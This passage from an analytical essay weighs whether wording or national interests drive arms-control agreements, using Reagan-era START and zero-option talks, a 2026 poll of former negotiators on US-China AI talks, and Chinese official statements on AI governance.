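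From May 1982 Reagan said the talks should improve stability by cutting the most dangerous weapons, which turned out to be mainly heavy Soviet land-based missiles. His administration described new American submarine missiles, cruise missiles and missile defences as stabilising, although some of them could help in a first strike. A Soviet general complained that Washington had discovered "a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles".

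The final treaty was much closer to the American starting position than to the Soviet one.

| Issue | United States, 1985 | Soviet Union, 1985 | START I, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | No new limits | New limits as part of the deal | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Special cuts | No special cuts | Cut by half |
| Long-range cruise missiles on aircraft | Allow | Ban | Allowed, with generous counting rules |
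| Long-range cruise missiles on ships | No limits | Ban | High, unverified limits outside the main treaty |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Allow | Allowed, with restrictions |

The counting rules also favoured the United States. An American B-52 bomber could carry 20 cruise missiles but counted as carrying ten. Each side had a nominal limit of 6,000 warheads, but according to a Soviet analysis, the United States could deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400.

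It is less clear that the phrase persuaded Moscow to accept these terms. Gorbachev knew how uneven the bargain was and told Secretary of State James Baker that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". Cameron gives other reasons why Gorbachev consented: he thought small nuclear advantages were meaningless, wanted to spend less on weapons, and by 1991 needed Western money. "Strategic stability" then let him describe the result as equality, so he probably used it mainly to save face after he had decided to concede.

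The wording may have had more effect in Washington. In December 1982 the House of Representatives voted to cut production money for the MX, a new American missile. Four months later a presidential commission presented the MX, a smaller missile and arms talks as one plan for stability, and enough members of Congress supported a reduced version for it to pass. The plan also changed the weapons programme itself, so wording was not the only reason it succeeded.

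### Was the zero option meant to fail?

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel a planned deployment of American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own intermediate-range missiles. He called his proposals "bold, equitable" in the speech, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reprints in *Reagan's Zero Option*. Both sides would end up with none, but the Soviet Union would have to destroy missiles already in service, while the United States would only have to give up a plan.

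Critics charged that Washington had designed the offer for Moscow to refuse, so that the United States could deploy its missiles with less blame. Reagan's officials did see its publicity value. Edwin Meese, one of his closest advisers, later said it was useful against antinuclear feeling in Europe and as propaganda, according to History News Network, but he also said it carried out one of the administration's main objectives. An offer can be useful propaganda and still be sincere, and officials in the same government may want it for different reasons.

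Washington's behaviour in 1982 gives the charge more support. That summer the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise in which the United States would give up its Pershing II missiles but still deploy cruise missiles. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* recounts that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had championed the zero option, fought the compromise. In The White House's *Private INF Exchange* (1982), Reagan directed negotiators to keep pressing for zero but not to close the private channel, which suggests that he had not ruled out a deal. The Kremlin rejected the compromise too.

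Time described the zero option as a public relations triumph that was "simply nonnegotiable" in Geneva. Wu describes how the Soviet position then changed in stages. Gorbachev first dropped the demand to count British and French missiles. In October 1986 he proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in Europe and limiting warheads elsewhere to 100, and in April 1987 he agreed to zero worldwide.

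The zero option is strong evidence for the sceptics, because Moscow refused the demand under one leader and accepted an even broader version under another. The deal had also become more valuable to the Soviet Union. NATO had begun deploying the American missiles in late 1983, so by 1987 the deal would remove weapons that could already reach Soviet territory.

But Reagan's framing of the offer may have limited his choices. After years of calling zero the best solution, his administration could not easily reject it when Gorbachev said yes. A government that makes a generous-sounding proposal for show risks a rival later accepting it.

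### What former negotiators expect from AI talks

People who have negotiated with China are mostly pessimistic about what AI talks can achieve. In Kimmel's small 2026 poll, the seven former American officials, who had taken part in talks under Obama, Trump or Biden, were less hopeful than the six people from Track II talks (unofficial meetings between experts) or AI safety work.

Respondents rated each of the twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and again for its value in reducing serious risks. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress, which is a much lower standard than a government's consent to a binding duty. Four topics did best on the two ratings combined:

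- limiting help from AI models with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from groups that are not states
- AI and nuclear weapons

The first three concern threats from outsiders that both governments want to stop, as a theory based on interests would predict. Both groups also broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable, and the former officials' doubts seem to have been more about the politics of the talks than about the risks. A more alarming description of the dangers might therefore not have made them more hopeful.

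The results can't support much more than that, because neither group was a random sample. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating from 2 to 5 would raise the average by more than 0.4 points. The poll also compared topics, not different wordings of the same proposal.

Kimmel reports that those who take a harder line on China raise another doubt. Either government may want talks that achieve nothing, because such talks give it something to announce at a summit, make it look responsible, or delay binding rules. If so, friendly wording could help a government avoid an obligation while appearing to move towards one.

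### How much can beliefs and wording change?

One reply to the sceptics is that a government acts on what it believes its interests are. As the earlier payoff example showed, a government that fears disaster has less reason to race. Gorbachev told his colleagues in May 1987 that the Soviet Union was safe as long as it could retaliate, and that matching every American weapon would ruin their plans for socialism. Earlier Soviet leaders had drawn a different conclusion from a similar military balance.

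Gorbachev's case shows that beliefs matter, but not that American wording changed them. Some Soviet foreign ministry experts agreed with Washington that missiles in fixed silos were destabilising because a first strike could destroy them, but Soviet researchers had worried about this weakness since the 1960s. McGuire gives the Cuban missile crisis as an example of an event that probably changed beliefs. American-Soviet nuclear talks had produced nothing substantial before the crisis, and nine months after it the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban.

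Wording may matter more when a decision is close or depends on a legislature. A "shall" in the draft Paris Agreement could have sent the treaty to a hostile US Senate, although changing it to "should" also weakened the duty. A president who has 65 of the 67 senators needed to approve a treaty may care a great deal about a sentence that lets two more vote yes, but that sentence would not help a president who has only 40.

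There are also signs that China's interests in AI are not fixed. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists. In 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". A Communist Party meeting in July 2024 called for monitoring AI safety. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries" in AI and said China was ready to discuss "robust rules" through the UN.

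These statements show that limits on AI are an acceptable subject in Chinese politics, and an American proposal that borrowed their language might be easier for Beijing to discuss. But none of the official statements proposes a cap on training or foreign inspections. MIRI, which campaigns for such limits, selected these statements because they were encouraging. Several of the strongest warnings come from scientists such as Yi Zeng, who signed a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments but does not speak for the government.

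China may be interested in writing rules as well as having them. Its 2025 white paper has a chapter on "leading" the governance of new fields, including AI. *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, connects this chapter to China's wish to shape international norms. The United States used the phrase "strategic stability" in much the same way, so American officials have reason to examine what Chinese phrases about fairness would require.

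### Comparing the predictions with the record

If interests alone determine whether governments accept a binding obligation, their answer to a given obligation should change only when their circumstances change. If framing also matters, some governments should answer differently when the same obligation is presented differently.

| Situation | If only interests matter | If framing matters too | What happened |
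|---|---|---|---|
| Similar demand, new circumstances | The answer changes | The answer may change | Moscow refused zero in 1981 and accepted it in 1987 |
| Same duty, different presentation | The answer stays the same | The answer can change | Kennedy would remove missiles from Turkey secretly, but not in an open trade |
| Non-binding text, disliked vocabulary | Governments sign if it costs them little | Some governments refuse | Washington refused the Paris AI statement and endorsed the New Delhi one |
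| Heavy burden, agreeable words | Governments refuse unless they gain something else | Agreeable words win some consent | Moscow accepted START I while it badly needed money and calm |

The zero option is consistent with both predictions, but it shows that a change in circumstances can reverse a decision even when the wording is no gentler. START I does not help distinguish between the predictions, because Gorbachev had reasons to sign under almost any description of the treaty. The AI statements are only modest evidence that framing matters, because their hosts and political settings differed as well as their vocabulary.

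Kennedy's secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey is the hardest case for the sceptics, because an open trade would have required the United States to remove the same weapons. They could answer that an open trade would have damaged NATO and Kennedy's career, so his interests still explain the decision. That is reasonable, but it counts reputation among a government's interests, and presentation can affect reputation. They would then have to argue that such effects are usually small compared with the burden of the obligation. The cases here mostly support that argument for deep limits on weapons.
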